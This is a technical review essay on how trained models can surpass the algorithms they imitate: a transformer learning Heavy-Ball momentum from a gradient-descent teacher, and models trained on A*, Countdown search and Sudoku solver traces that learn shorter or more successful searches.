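| 0.5 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 5.9 |
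| 0.1 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 0.039 | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.98 to 1.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 1.2 |

As $n$ grows relative to $d$, all eigenvalues approach 1 and the best momentum coefficient, which is close to $d/n$, goes to zero. Heavy-Ball then approaches GD, and both methods nearly converge after one update. With 1,000 weights and as many examples as Huang and colleagues' theorem assumes, the best coefficient would be about 0.00006. A slow teacher with $\eta=0.4$ could still be improved on in that setting, but a larger learning rate would provide nearly all of the improvement. Cai and Cao therefore keep $n$ proportional to $d$. Their experiments use two examples per weight, where momentum should help considerably more than at the ratios their theorem covers.

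### Speed without momentum

GD can also match the best polynomial without momentum if its learning rate changes from step to step. The polynomial $P_2$ above factors into

$$(1-0.706\,\lambda)(1-1.276\,\lambda),$$

so two GD updates with learning rates 0.706 and 1.276 leave the same 0.9% of the squared error. *Acceleration via Fractal Learning Rate Schedules* (2021) describes the general version of this trick, with learning rates derived from the roots of Chebyshev polynomials. Some of these rates overshoot, which can make a run unstable along the way. In the two-step example, the update with rate 1.276 enlarges the error by about 21% in directions with eigenvalues near 1.73. Over longer runs the order of the learning rates becomes important, and the paper finds a fractal ordering that keeps the run stable.

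Varying the learning rate gives the best result only at the planned last step. After its first update, the two-step schedule leaves 13.6% of the squared error if the smaller rate comes first and 23.9% if the larger rate does, while Heavy-Ball leaves 9.1%. Heavy-Ball has the lowest possible average error after every step of the same run, so it also minimises the sum of these errors, which is the loss when every step is compared with the true answer.

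## Which parts of the training are needed, and what counts as discovery

According to Cai and Cao's theorem, a transformer that copies gradient descent and then trains on the true answer ends up with Heavy-Ball. The theorem doesn't establish whether a simpler procedure would lead to the same result. Their experiments test this by leaving out parts of the procedure.

### Experiments with parts left out

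Cai and Cao used problems with either 16 weights and 32 examples or 12 weights and 24 examples. The model wrote 24 steps, and the GD teacher had a learning rate of 0.5. Like Huang and colleagues' network, theirs is a single linear attention layer. For 16 weights, its two matrices have 6,728 entries. All started at small random values, and Adam, a standard training algorithm, adjusted them on batches of 6,144 new problems.

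Each estimate in the input came with a step code, a row of 24 digits whose single 1 marks the step number. The model could therefore distinguish its earlier estimates from one another, unlike Huang and colleagues' network.

| Training | Step codes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GD's steps, then the true answer | Yes | Close to well-tuned Heavy-Ball |
| GD's steps, then the true answer | No | Close to GD |
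| GD's steps only | Yes | Close to GD |
| The true answer only | Yes | Training broke down |

The model that trained only on GD's steps had the same network as the successful one, including the step codes. It could have used its earlier estimates to build up momentum, but matching its targets didn't require this. In these experiments, the model continued from its own estimates in both stages, because Cai and Cao dropped teacher forcing from the first stage. Only the targets changed between the stages, so the improvement must come from them.

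Part of it could still come from a larger learning rate and not from momentum. Cai and Cao compare their model with the teacher but not with GD at its best learning rate. With two examples per weight, however, a better learning rate helps only a little. The next table gives the percentage of the initial squared error that remains on average, for very large problems with this ratio. (For 16 weights, the figures would differ somewhat.)

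| Steps | GD, $\eta=0.5$ | GD, $\eta=0.667$ (the best fixed rate) | Heavy-Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.05 |

After ten steps, GD with the best fixed learning rate removes a little over 40% of the teacher's remaining error, while Heavy-Ball reduces that error by a factor of about 60. A model that stays close to Heavy-Ball over 24 steps is therefore doing more than running GD with a better learning rate.

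The result without step codes follows from what the layer can then compute. In the simplified layer that the theorem covers, the update would be

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-a\,Sw_t+b\,Sw^\star+c\,(w_1+\dots+w_t),$$

with the same three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ at every step. Momentum requires a positive weight on the latest estimate and a negative one on the estimate before it, but here all estimates get the same weight $c$. Their sum also keeps growing as the estimates approach the answer, so the model can settle there only if $c$ is close to zero and $a$ equals $b$. What remains is GD with a fixed learning rate.

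With step codes, the layer can give each earlier estimate its own weight at each step, for a total of 276 weights over 24 steps. In the trained model, the block of $W$ that compares step codes had clearly nonzero entries for pairs of different steps, which suggests the model used its earlier estimates.

Even so, the layer cannot follow the Heavy-Ball formula exactly, because its coefficient on $Sw_t$ is the same at every step, while the best learning rate for Heavy-Ball changes over the first few steps. The model compensates by mixing in older estimates, and in the theorem it runs one step behind Heavy-Ball. It has learned to produce nearly the same sequence of estimates, though not necessarily by the same formula.

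### What the teacher contributes

Training on the true answer from a random start failed consistently. Cai and Cao tried it with 12 and 16 weights and 32 examples, at several learning rates. The gradients became infinite or undefined, and smaller learning rates only delayed this. The model got new problems after each failure, and a run ended only after 20 failures in a row, so unlucky data cannot explain this.

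Training from the same kind of random start did not break down in the imitation stage, where the model also had to continue from its own estimates. Long chains of its own steps are therefore not enough to explain the breakdown. A more likely cause is that the true answer is a harder target for the early steps. It favours large corrections, which bring the model closer to the point where errors grow from step to step. With two examples per weight, the eigenvalues of $S$ reach about 2.9 in large problems. GD with a learning rate of 0.5 is stable for eigenvalues up to 4, but Heavy-Ball with its long-run coefficients is stable only up to 3. Training on the true answer thus pushes the model towards settings that are only just stable.

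Once the estimates start to grow, they can explode. In the experiments, an attention score could include the product of two estimates, and the score then multiplied a third. An estimate of size 10 that was cubed at every step would exceed the largest 64-bit floating-point number after six steps. The theorem excludes such products by fixing one block of $W$ at zero. It also assumes gradient flow, under which the loss never rises, so training cannot jump into an unstable region.

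A copy of GD is a much safer starting point because all of its steps are already stable. It also starts with a low loss. In the theorem's setting, GD's squared errors over any number of steps add up to less than three quarters of the initial squared error. For a model that outputs zero at each of 24 steps, the total is 24 times the initial squared error. Cai and Cao use this low starting loss to prove that the second stage succeeds.

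The teacher seems to have no influence on the final method. Heavy-Ball's best coefficients depend on the data, not the teacher's learning rate, and the theorem covers teachers with any rate from 0.4 to 0.9. The experiments therefore suggest that the model needs a stable starting point, but not that it has to come from GD. Training might also succeed without a teacher if the model began with short chains, or if the layer could not multiply estimates with one another. Cai and Cao did not test either condition.

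The experiments also differ from the theorem in most other respects. The theorem requires at least ten examples per weight, a special starting point for the parameters, teacher forcing in the first stage and idealised training. Cai and Cao report similar results when they followed the theoretical setting strictly, but they can hardly have matched the number of steps, since a condition in their appendix implies chains of more than 100,000 steps and the experiments used 24. The experiments therefore do little to confirm the theorem as stated. They are more useful as separate evidence that the effect also occurs in small problems with ordinary training.

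### Faster methods learned from answers alone

Researchers had trained networks to speed up known algorithms long before this, and without recording the algorithms' steps. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, worked on representing a signal as a combination of a few elements from a fixed dictionary. A standard method for this, ISTA, alternates between two operations. It takes a gradient step that reduces the reconstruction error, and then shrinks every coefficient $x$ towards zero:

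$$x\mapsto \operatorname{sign}(x)\max(|x|-\theta,0).$$

With $\theta=0.2$, for example, a coefficient of 0.5 becomes 0.3 and one of 0.1 becomes zero. After enough rounds, only a few coefficients remain nonzero.

Gregor and LeCun turned a fixed number of these rounds into the layers of a network and let training choose the matrices and thresholds. *Tradeoffs between Convergence Speed and Reconstruction Accuracy in Inverse Problems* (2016) describes a loss that compares only the network's last output with the solution the slow method eventually reaches, so the layers in between have no targets. *Ada-LISTA* (2020) reports that the trained network was substantially faster than both ISTA and FISTA, a version of ISTA accelerated by something like momentum. A second network, based on coordinate descent, reached the same error as that algorithm with a tenth of the computation.

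These networks did not need recorded steps because the old algorithm was already part of their design. According to a page on NYU's website, the researchers built the network to follow the structure of ISTA or FISTA. Cai and Cao's transformer starts without such a structure and learns it in the imitation stage. In both cases, training on answers improves an iterative method already in place.

It is often hard to say what such a network has learned. Takabe and Wadayama (2020), in *Convergence Acceleration via Chebyshev Step*, studied a simpler case in which each layer performs one GD update and training can change only the learning rates. Training made GD faster by setting a different learning rate for each layer. Their shorter paper, *Theoretical Interpretation of Learned Step Size in Deep-Unfolded Gradient Descent* (2020), points out that conventional theory did not explain these rates.

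They found that the learned rates resemble Chebyshev steps, the schedule based on Chebyshev polynomials. For $T$ steps and eigenvalues between $\ell$ and $L$, these are

$$\eta_t=\frac{2}{L+\ell+(L-\ell)\cos\frac{(2t+1)\pi}{2T}},\qquad t=0,\dots,T-1.$$

For three steps on the two-weight problem, with eigenvalues 0.5 and 2, the Chebyshev step sizes are 0.53, 0.80 and 1.67. Takabe and Wadayama proved that Chebyshev steps reach the best possible long-run convergence rate without momentum.

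The algorithm training finds depends on what the network can adjust. If only the learning rates can vary, training finds something close to Chebyshev steps. If the network can also combine earlier estimates, it can find Heavy-Ball. Without step codes, Cai and Cao's transformer can do neither, because it has to apply the same rule at every step. *Understanding the Learned Iterative Soft Thresholding Algorithm with matrix factorization* (2017) reports a similar result for sparse coding, where networks were less effective when all layers shared parameters.

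Transformers can also learn iterative methods from answers alone. Cai and Cao cite von Oswald and colleagues (2023), whose transformers solved linear regression by gradient descent, and Ahn and colleagues (2023), who showed that deep transformers can learn a version that rescales the gradient. Fu and colleagues (2023) found behaviour closer to Newton's method, and Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) found a variant of gradient descent that includes momentum. In most of this work, each layer performs one update inside the network, and the model doesn't write out intermediate estimates. Huang and colleagues mention a looped transformer by Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), which applies the same layer repeatedly and learns multi-step gradient descent while predicting the answer directly.

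More recent proofs cover other textbook methods. One 2026 paper that Cai and Cao list shows that looped transformers learn the power method, which finds the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, and another is about normalised gradient descent for logistic regression.

Earlier networks had already found faster methods without being trained on a teacher's steps, and some of those methods used momentum. Cai and Cao's contribution is to show that a model can first learn to write out a teacher's steps and then move on to a better method, and to prove which method it reaches.

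### Whether "discovery" is the right word

Cai and Cao claim only that Heavy-Ball was new to the model, so the method's age does not weaken the result. It even helped that the method was already known, because they could compare the model's estimates with a known formula. *Tradeoffs between Convergence Speed and Reconstruction Accuracy in Inverse Problems* notes that Gregor and LeCun had no mathematical explanation for why their network beat the known methods.

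A stronger objection is that the experiment's design determines the answer. The second-stage loss rewards a low average error, and Heavy-Ball has the lowest average error possible. Someone who knew Pedregosa and Scieur's work could have predicted the result before training started.

However, the existence of a best solution doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. The model trained only on the true answer had the same network, loss and best solution, but never reached that solution. The researchers gave the layer step codes and access to its earlier estimates but did not build in momentum, and the layer could have combined those estimates in many other ways. It seems fair to say that the model discovered Heavy-Ball within the range of methods that the researchers' design allowed. The model did not discover that earlier estimates might be worth using, since the design already made them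 available.

The learned coefficients also fit only one kind of data. Cai and Cao drew all their training and test problems from the same Gaussian distribution. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, proved that their copy of GD also works on quite different features.

A small change in the data could make Heavy-Ball, the faster method, fail. In a large problem with two examples per weight, making every feature 10% larger raises the largest eigenvalue from about 2.9 to 3.5. Along the corresponding eigenvector, GD with a learning rate of 0.5 still shrinks the error to 76% of its size at each step, but Heavy-Ball with the long-run coefficients for the original data would enlarge it by about 70%. If the transformer follows Heavy-Ball closely, it is faster than its teacher on problems like those it was trained on, but it fails sooner as problems become less like them.

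Other learned methods are similarly specialised. According to *Ada-LISTA*, Gregor and LeCun's network works well for signals from the same distribution as its training data. *Ada-LISTA* takes the dictionary as an input, so one network can handle different dictionaries. Cai and Cao's transformer already has some of this flexibility, since every problem comes with new features and new weights. Only its coefficients are specialised. Since the Heavy-Ball form is best for any distribution of eigenvalues, a model trained on other data should learn the same Heavy-Ball form with different coefficients. But the theorem does not prove this, and a model with fixed coefficients cannot adjust them to a new problem.

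The student is also limited to 24 steps, because the step codes have only 24 positions and there is no code or set of learned weights for a 25th. Huang and colleagues' copy of GD has no such limit, because it applies the same update each time. In this respect, the student's learned procedure is less general than its teacher's.

Heavy-Ball does not need the number of steps to be fixed in advance, unlike Chebyshev steps, which are defined using that number (*Accelerating Convergence of Stein Variational Gradient Descent via Deep Unfolding*, 2024). A transformer whose codes marked how far back an estimate lies rather than its absolute position might therefore be able to continue Heavy-Ball indefinitely. Cai and Cao leave other kinds of codes to future work.

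Finally, one could object that the model beats its teacher only because it gets better information. GD computes its steps from the examples alone, whereas the second stage of training supplies the hidden weights. A model trained only on GD's steps only learns to copy GD, so the extra information clearly matters.

But all 24 targets for a problem are the same list of true weights, so they don't show what a good intermediate estimate looks like. The teacher, GD, could also have produced these targets. The outputs have no noise and there are more examples than weights, so GD reaches the true weights if it runs for long enough. For an eigenvalue of 0.086, about the lowest in large problems with two examples per weight, 300 updates with a learning rate of 0.5 reduce the error to roughly two millionths of its initial size. Researchers could run GD for several hundred updates and use the last estimate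 as the target for all 24 of the model's steps. The model would then be learning to reach in 24 steps an answer that its teacher reaches in several hundred.

Gregor and LeCun similarly computed their training targets with coordinate descent, according to the survey *Deep Learning Methods for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2020). The survey adds that these targets may not be the sparsest solutions, so a network that matched them perfectly would have the same shortcoming. A slow teacher can therefore supply the answers for training a faster student if its final answers are good. If the outputs contain noise, or if there are fewer examples than weights, GD does not reach the true weights however long it runs. In those cases, the true answer contains information that the teacher could not have supplied, and the objection is much stronger.

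## How models trained on search traces come to search with fewer steps

In linear regression, each step is an estimate of the true weights, so the true weights can serve as the target for every step. A maze search has no such target, because its steps record which cells the algorithm looked at, and the correct path does not show which cell to look at next. Researchers who want a model to search faster than its teacher have therefore mostly relied on self-training with a filter that favours short successful searches.

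### A\* and its written trace

A\*, the teacher in Valmeekam and colleagues' maze experiments, keeps a frontier of cells it has found but not yet examined. At each step, it examines the frontier cell with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps left. The estimate, called the heuristic, can be the distance to the goal along the grid, ignoring walls. A\* then moves the examined cell to the closed set and adds its neighbours to the frontier. It stops when it moves the goal to the closed set.

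*Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) gives the full trace for a 3 × 3 maze with the start at (0, 2) and the goal at (1, 0). In the trace, "create" adds a cell to the frontier and "close" moves it to the closed set.

| Line | Operation | Cell | Steps from start | Estimated steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | create | (0, 2) | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | close | (0, 2) | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | create | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
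| 4 | close | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | create | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | create | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | close | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | create | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | close | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |

Each line takes five tokens, so the trace is 45 tokens long. The path itself follows the trace.

After line 6, the cells (0, 0) and (1, 1) are tied, each with a sum of 3. Here both are next to the goal, but in a larger maze one of two tied cells might lead to a dead end, and choosing it would make the trace longer.

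Ties matter because A\* leaves little else to improve. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026) cites a classical result that A\* examines the fewest items of any algorithm with the same heuristic information. The heuristic must be consistent, meaning its estimate never falls by more than the length of the step taken. Suppose the shortest path through a grid has length 10. To be sure that no path is shorter, an algorithm must examine every cell where the distance travelled plus the estimated distance remaining is below 10, because a shorter path might run through it. A\* can choose freely only among cells where that sum is exactly 10.

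### Selecting the shortest traces

Lehnert and colleagues nevertheless trained a transformer, Searchformer, to write shorter traces than A\*. Their main test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks and a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The puzzles had two boxes on a 7 × 7 grid, and the network had about 45 million parameters. The procedure was:

1. Train the network on traces from a version of A\* that breaks ties at random and adds neighbours in random order.
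2. Sample 32 responses from the model for each training puzzle.
3. Keep the shortest response that ends in an optimal plan, provided it is shorter than the puzzle's original trace. Otherwise keep the original.
4. Train the model for another 10,000 steps on the resulting data.
5. Repeat from step 2, for three rounds in all.

The randomness in the first step is essential because a perfect copy of a deterministic A\* would write the same trace 32 times, leaving nothing to select from.

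Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, write the objective of filtered self-training as

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim f_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\mathbf 1\big[M(y\mid x)>\tau\big]\,\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ is a trace that the model $f_\theta$ wrote for it, and $M$ scores the trace. The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise.

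Selecting the shortest of 32 samples is quite a strong filter. If all 32 responses end in optimal plans, the shortest is on average at about the 3rd percentile of the lengths the model produces for that puzzle. Training then makes such short responses more common, and the next round selects from the improved distribution.

With 32 samples per puzzle, a shortcut that appears in 5% of responses will turn up at least once for about 81% of puzzles, and one that appears in 0.1% of responses will turn up for only 3%. But with 100,000 training puzzles, 3% is still some 3,000 examples, from which the model may learn when the shortcut applies. Repeated rounds can therefore make a very rare behaviour common.

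The next table shows the results on 200 new puzzles. A puzzle counts as solved if any of 64 responses solves it. The last column shows the length of A\*'s trace divided by that of the model's shortest trace, averaged over puzzles for which the model found an optimal plan.

| Training | Parameters (millions) | Solved (%) | Solved optimally (%) | A\* length / model length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 45 | 90.3 | 86.8 | – |
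| A\* traces | 45 | 92.5 | 90.8 | 0.92 |
| After round 1 | 45 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 1.06 |
| After round 2 | 45 | 96.0 | 93.4 | 1.18 |
| After round 3 | 45 | 95.5 | 93.7 | 1.34 |
| A\* traces | 175 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 0.93 |
| Plans only | 757 | 96.5 | 92.2 | – |

Imitation alone did not make the model faster than A\*. After three rounds of selection, its traces were 26.8% shorter than A\*'s, averaged over all responses with an optimal plan rather than only the best of 64. Lehnert and colleagues compared lengths puzzle by puzzle and found that the improvement was not confined to easy puzzles.

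The gains in accuracy are less certain, since three percentage points is only six puzzles. A\* solves every puzzle optimally, so Searchformer is still less reliable than its teacher.

### What a shorter trace can mean

Searchformer could use fewer tokens without searching any better. In the 3 × 3 example, leaving out the four "close" lines would shorten the trace by 44%, and leaving out the two numbers at the end of each line would shorten it by 40%. Neither change would affect which cells the search examines. Skipped bookkeeping could easily explain a saving of 26.8%.

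Better tie-breaking could also shorten the search. When two states are tied, the random teacher sometimes picks the better one by luck, and the filter favours those runs. If the lucky choices share a pattern, the model can learn it and use it to break ties. It would still be following A\*, which leaves tie-breaking open.

A larger gain could come from a better heuristic. The guarantee for A\* compares it only with algorithms that use the same estimates, and the Sokoban estimate is crude. It adds up the distances from each box to the nearest dock and ignores the worker's position. Suppose one box is one cell from its dock, but the worker needs four moves to get behind it. The plan takes five moves, but the initial estimate is 1. A\* must examine every position the worker can reach in up to three moves before it can finish, because the moves so far plus the estimate total less than 5 at each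 one. A model that has learned to go straight behind the box can skip most of these positions.

Finally, Searchformer does not have to prove that its plan is optimal. A\* does much of its work to rule out shorter plans, whereas the filter only checks whether the final plan is optimal. A model can pass by guessing well and stopping early. The guess will sometimes be wrong, but that is acceptable if the model gets 64 attempts.

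Lehnert and colleagues did not establish their conclusion that Searchformer has stopped imitating A\* and discovered a new way of solving the puzzles. They counted tokens rather than the states examined, and their filter did not check whether the trace was a valid search. A model also need not rely on the search it writes, as Valmeekam and colleagues showed with maze models trained on traces from the wrong maze.

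Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Dualformer*, a follow-up from largely the same group, provide some evidence for skipped bookkeeping. They observed that Searchformer's shorter traces sketch the search, and they decided to remove parts of the traces deliberately. For each training example, they chose at random whether to keep the full A\* trace or to drop the "close" lines, the costs as well, 30% of the "create" lines on top of that, or the entire trace. On new 30 × 30 mazes, the resulting model found an optimal path in 97.6% of cases, compared with 93.3% for a model trained on complete traces, and it used 45.5% fewer reasoning steps. (Here too, one success in 64 responses was enough.)

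The 45.5% cannot be compared directly with the 26.8%, because the task was different and the comparison model had not gone through Searchformer's rounds of selection. But Su and colleagues' results show that removing much of the bookkeeping can even help a transformer. Searchformer seems most likely to run a pruned version of A\*, perhaps with some learned estimate of which states are promising.

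### Learning from flawed searches

A\* is hard to improve on because it is already efficient. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used much weaker teacher algorithms. The task was Countdown, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, to reach 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, a player can compute 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18.

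The teachers were 12 search strategies, two of them versions of depth-first search and ten of breadth-first search. Depth-first search follows one line of play to the end before it backtracks. Breadth-first search extends several lines in parallel, and these versions kept one to five new branches at each point. Each strategy used one of two rough estimates of how close the remaining numbers were to the target or to one of its factors.

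These strategies waste a lot of effort. In one recorded search for the problem above, the sixth set of numbers generated was 30 and 12, which gives 18 in one subtraction. But the search was breadth-first, so it generated 24 more sets before trying that subtraction.

Gandhi and colleagues trained a transformer with 250 million parameters on 500,000 such searches, only 57% of which reached the target. It solved 51.3% of new problems, while an identical network trained on 500,000 correct solutions with no searching solved 25.7%. Training on failed attempts and recoveries was therefore more useful than training only on correct solutions, at least when each model generated a single response.

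The imitating model did slightly worse than its teachers' average. Its task was harder because the teachers' software computes every result exactly, while the model had to do the arithmetic itself and made about two errors per search. Its searches shared the most states with a depth-first strategy, but the average overlap was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model did not simply adopt one of the 12 strategies.

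Gandhi and colleagues then tried to improve the model in two ways. First, they used a self-training method called STaR. They collected 100,000 of the model's correct searches, retrained it on them, and repeated this three times. Second, they used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct and short searches. Accuracy on new problems rose by about five percentage points with STaR and six with reinforcement learning, which brought the model roughly level with its teachers' average.

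The improved models also solved about 36% of the training problems on which the recorded search had failed. For many of these problems, however, one of the other 11 strategies might have succeeded, so a model could solve them by switching to that strategy. The models solved about 4% of a separate set of problems that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

Pruning alone cannot explain the 4%, because a pruned search examines only some of the states its teacher examined and so cannot reach a solution that the teacher never reached. The models must have mixed strategies or explored branches that every teacher would have discarded. They may have done so by accident, since a model that misapplies its teachers' rules will occasionally reach a solution. The improved models mostly made fewer arithmetic errors and chose better among old strategies. They visited more of the states that strategies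 based on the target's factors would visit, and they reached solutions in fewer states.

### Hints from the correct solution

Most work since these 2024 results still starts by training models to imitate search traces, but changes what comes after. Moon and colleagues also used the correct solution to each training problem, which filtering does not use.

Giving the model the beginning of a solution made its searches much more successful. When it was given one of the three operations, 73% of its searches on training problems reached the target, and when it was given two, 92% did. But the model was unlikely to have written these traces by itself, and Moon and colleagues worried that training on them would damage its ability to search. They therefore inserted the hints into the model's own failed searches.

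For example, suppose the numbers are 56, 58, 15 and 8, and the target is 25. The model correctly starts with 58 − 56 = 2, but then tries 8 × 2 = 16 and fails to reach the target. The procedure replaces this operation with 15 + 8 = 23, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue. The remaining numbers are now 2 and 23, which add up to 25. The final trace still contains the earlier failed attempts, and the model learns to arrive at the right operation after exploring others.

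Moon and colleagues then used reinforcement learning. The next table shows the percentage of new problems each model solved. All the models had first been trained in the same kind of way to imitate flawed searches.

| Training after imitation | Targets seen in training | New targets |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 65.1 | 65.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with a bonus for steps on the correct path | 66.0 | 66.5 |
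| Training on traces with hints, then reinforcement learning | 74.8 | 73.3 |

Filtered self-training before reinforcement learning made training more stable but did not improve final accuracy. Hints probably helped more because they add operations the model would rarely have tried. The bonus had little effect, perhaps because the model can get it only by finding those operations itself.

The correct solution plays a similar role here to the true weights in Cai and Cao's second stage, since it provides a target beyond anything the teacher wrote. But the hints also specify which operations to use, while the true weights don't specify how to reach them. The final model's accuracy is about 16 percentage points above the symbolic teachers' average, so it clearly solves problems on which a typical teacher fails. Because the researchers inserted the missing steps during training, this accuracy is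 weaker evidence that the model discovered a strategy than it would have been without hints.

### Departing from a depth-first teacher

In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how far a model departs from its teacher. Their teacher was a single depth-first search strategy, which solved 57% of 500,000 Countdown problems. They trained one 17-million-parameter model to imitate these searches and another on only the correct solutions the searches contained.

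The imitating model was inefficient on the same problems as its teacher, needing many attempts where the depth-first search hit many dead ends. Increasing the model's size from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not help, because even the 17-million-parameter model was close to the ceiling set by its training data. Training on a mixture of 32 strategies raised accuracy, but again only to just below what perfect execution of those strategies would have achieved.

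When Qin and colleagues gave both models the same amount of computation, the model trained only on solutions did better than the one trained on search traces. The solutions-only model wrote many independent solutions, and a program checked whether any was correct. The model solved most problems within ten attempts. This qualifies Gandhi and colleagues' comparison, in which a model trained on solutions had one attempt while the model trained on search traces could try many possibilities in a single response.

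On hard Sudoku puzzles, by contrast, imitating the search worked better. These puzzles require filling 50 to 60 cells, compared with three operations in Countdown, so one early mistake can ruin a long solution. When Qin and colleagues chained two Countdown problems together, the solutions-only model's advantage shrank and sometimes reversed.

They also found that the model didn't need to write out every step of the search. It solved 124 of 200 test problems when trained on traces that skipped one intermediate step, compared with 102 when trained on full traces. As with *Dualformer*, the model could apparently do the skipped step internally, which left more room to search within the same 4,096-token limit.

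Qin and colleagues then continued training the imitating model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct results and adding no new problems. The model then solved nearly 70% of the test problems, compared with the teacher's 57%. The researchers also measured the overlap between the problems that the model and the teacher solved within a given number of mistakes. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of problems both solved divided by the number at least one solved. This overlap fell after reinforcement learning, and they conclude that the model had discovered new strategies.

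After reinforcement learning, the model often made a different number of mistakes on a problem than the teacher did, so it was exploring possibilities in a different order. A lower Jaccard index is not enough to show this, because the index also falls when the model solves additional problems. If the teacher solves 57 of 100 problems and the model solves the same 57 plus 13 others, the index is 57/70, or 0.81, even if the model searches exactly like the teacher on the first 57.

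The higher accuracy also means that the model can't just be running the teacher's search with some branches removed. The teacher fails mainly because it discards sets of numbers that look too far from the target. With a target of 16, for example, it would discard 96 and 6, whose sum is 86 too high, although 96 ÷ 6 = 16. To solve problems that the teacher fails, the model has to explore some of the branches that the teacher discards.

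This is the clearest case in Countdown of a model going beyond its teacher without being shown how. The new strategy may still be close to the old one, since a depth-first search that orders branches better and prunes them less aggressively would fit all of these results.

### Learning where to guess

In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025) isolated one part of a search strategy, the choice of what to try next. They first trained a transformer with 42 million parameters to imitate recorded runs of a Sudoku solver. The solver fills in every cell that the basic rules determine. When the rules determine no more cells, it guesses a digit, and it backtracks if the guess leads to a contradiction. The trained model solved about 99% of randomly generated puzzles.

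They then replaced the strategy with a simpler one, in which the model makes a single guess and applies the basic rules. If this does not complete the puzzle, the model starts again with no memory of the failed attempt. This often works, because about 99.8% of the puzzles have at least one guess after which the basic rules suffice. They trained the model only on successful guesses.

If the model assigns total probability $p$ to successful guesses, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore saves five attempts, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 saves only about 0.14. The usual training loss does not directly measure the expected number of attempts. Giannoulis and colleagues derived a loss that reflects expected search length, and it produced shorter searches than the usual loss.

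The one-guess method outperformed the imitated search with multiple levels of guessing. Giannoulis and colleagues attribute this to the training data, since a model that imitates a full search learns to reproduce its wrong guesses. Next-token prediction treats every recorded token as correct.

The researchers also compared the model with an oracle that has the correct digit for every empty cell but no information about which cells make the rest of the puzzle easy. The model's searches compared favourably in length, so it must have learned a good deal about which cells are worth guessing. This is a clearer example of a learned heuristic than Searchformer, because the researchers designed only the one-guess strategy and the model learned how to choose the cells.

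A good heuristic should depend only on the current state of the puzzle. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) found that transformers trained on a solver's accumulated record make predictions that also depend on how the solver reached that state. What they learn from one route does not carry over reliably to another route to the same state. Restarting without any record of failed attempts, as in the one-guess method, removes part of this problem.

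### A\* traces for proofs

Opedal and colleagues used logical proofs in English instead of puzzles, and pretrained language models with 1 and 3 billion parameters instead of small networks trained from scratch. The model receives some facts and rules and has to prove a given statement. A\* solves this task by repeatedly taking a known statement from a queue and deriving everything that follows from combining it with the statements already taken. Each conclusion becomes one step of the trace.

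The study compared three teachers: Dijkstra's algorithm, which works like A\* without a heuristic; A\* with a rough heuristic based on which statements the rules connect; and A\* with the true remaining distance as its heuristic. Before fine-tuning, the models could prove almost nothing. After fine-tuning on A\* traces, the 3-billion-parameter model proved more statements on the ProofWriter dataset than the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, which relied only on worked examples in its prompt.

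Efficiency here is the number of steps in the shortest proof divided by the number the model wrote. The fine-tuned models were mostly about as efficient as the algorithms they copied. But on ProofWriter, models trained on traces from A\* with the rough heuristic were more efficient than that algorithm, without any selection or reinforcement learning.

One likely reason is that the guarantee for A\* applies to the statements it takes from the queue, while the trace lists the conclusions it derives. In one of the study's examples, the task is to prove that Gary is quiet, given that he is nice. From "Gary is nice", the solver derives that he is furry and that he is smart. Only the first conclusion is needed, and two more steps complete the proof. The trace thus has four steps where three would be enough, an efficiency of 75%. A model that leaves out the unneeded conclusion reaches 100% even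 if it otherwise follows the same search.

An imperfect copy could easily drop such steps. The models always chose the most likely next token, and a useful conclusion may be easier to predict than the particular detour a rough heuristic takes. The comparison also favours the models somewhat, because their efficiency figure covers only correct proofs, while the algorithm's covers every test problem. If the models failed mostly on problems with long searches, they would look more efficient than they are. With or without this bias, the models appear to follow the algorithm's search with some steps removed.

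Opedal and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, in some runs with a reward based on A\*. If $x$ is the sum of A\*'s priority scores over the statements a correct proof uses, and $x^\star$ is the same sum for A\*'s own trace, the reward amounts to

$$r=2^{\,1-x/x^\star}.$$

An incorrect proof gets a reward of 0, a proof that matches A\* gets 1, and a proof with a 20% lower sum gets about 1.15. With reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model reached up to 93.5% accuracy and 97.5% efficiency on ProofWriter, compared with 79.6% and 94.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Rewarding correctness alone gave the highest accuracy, while rewards that also counted effort gave more efficient proofs.

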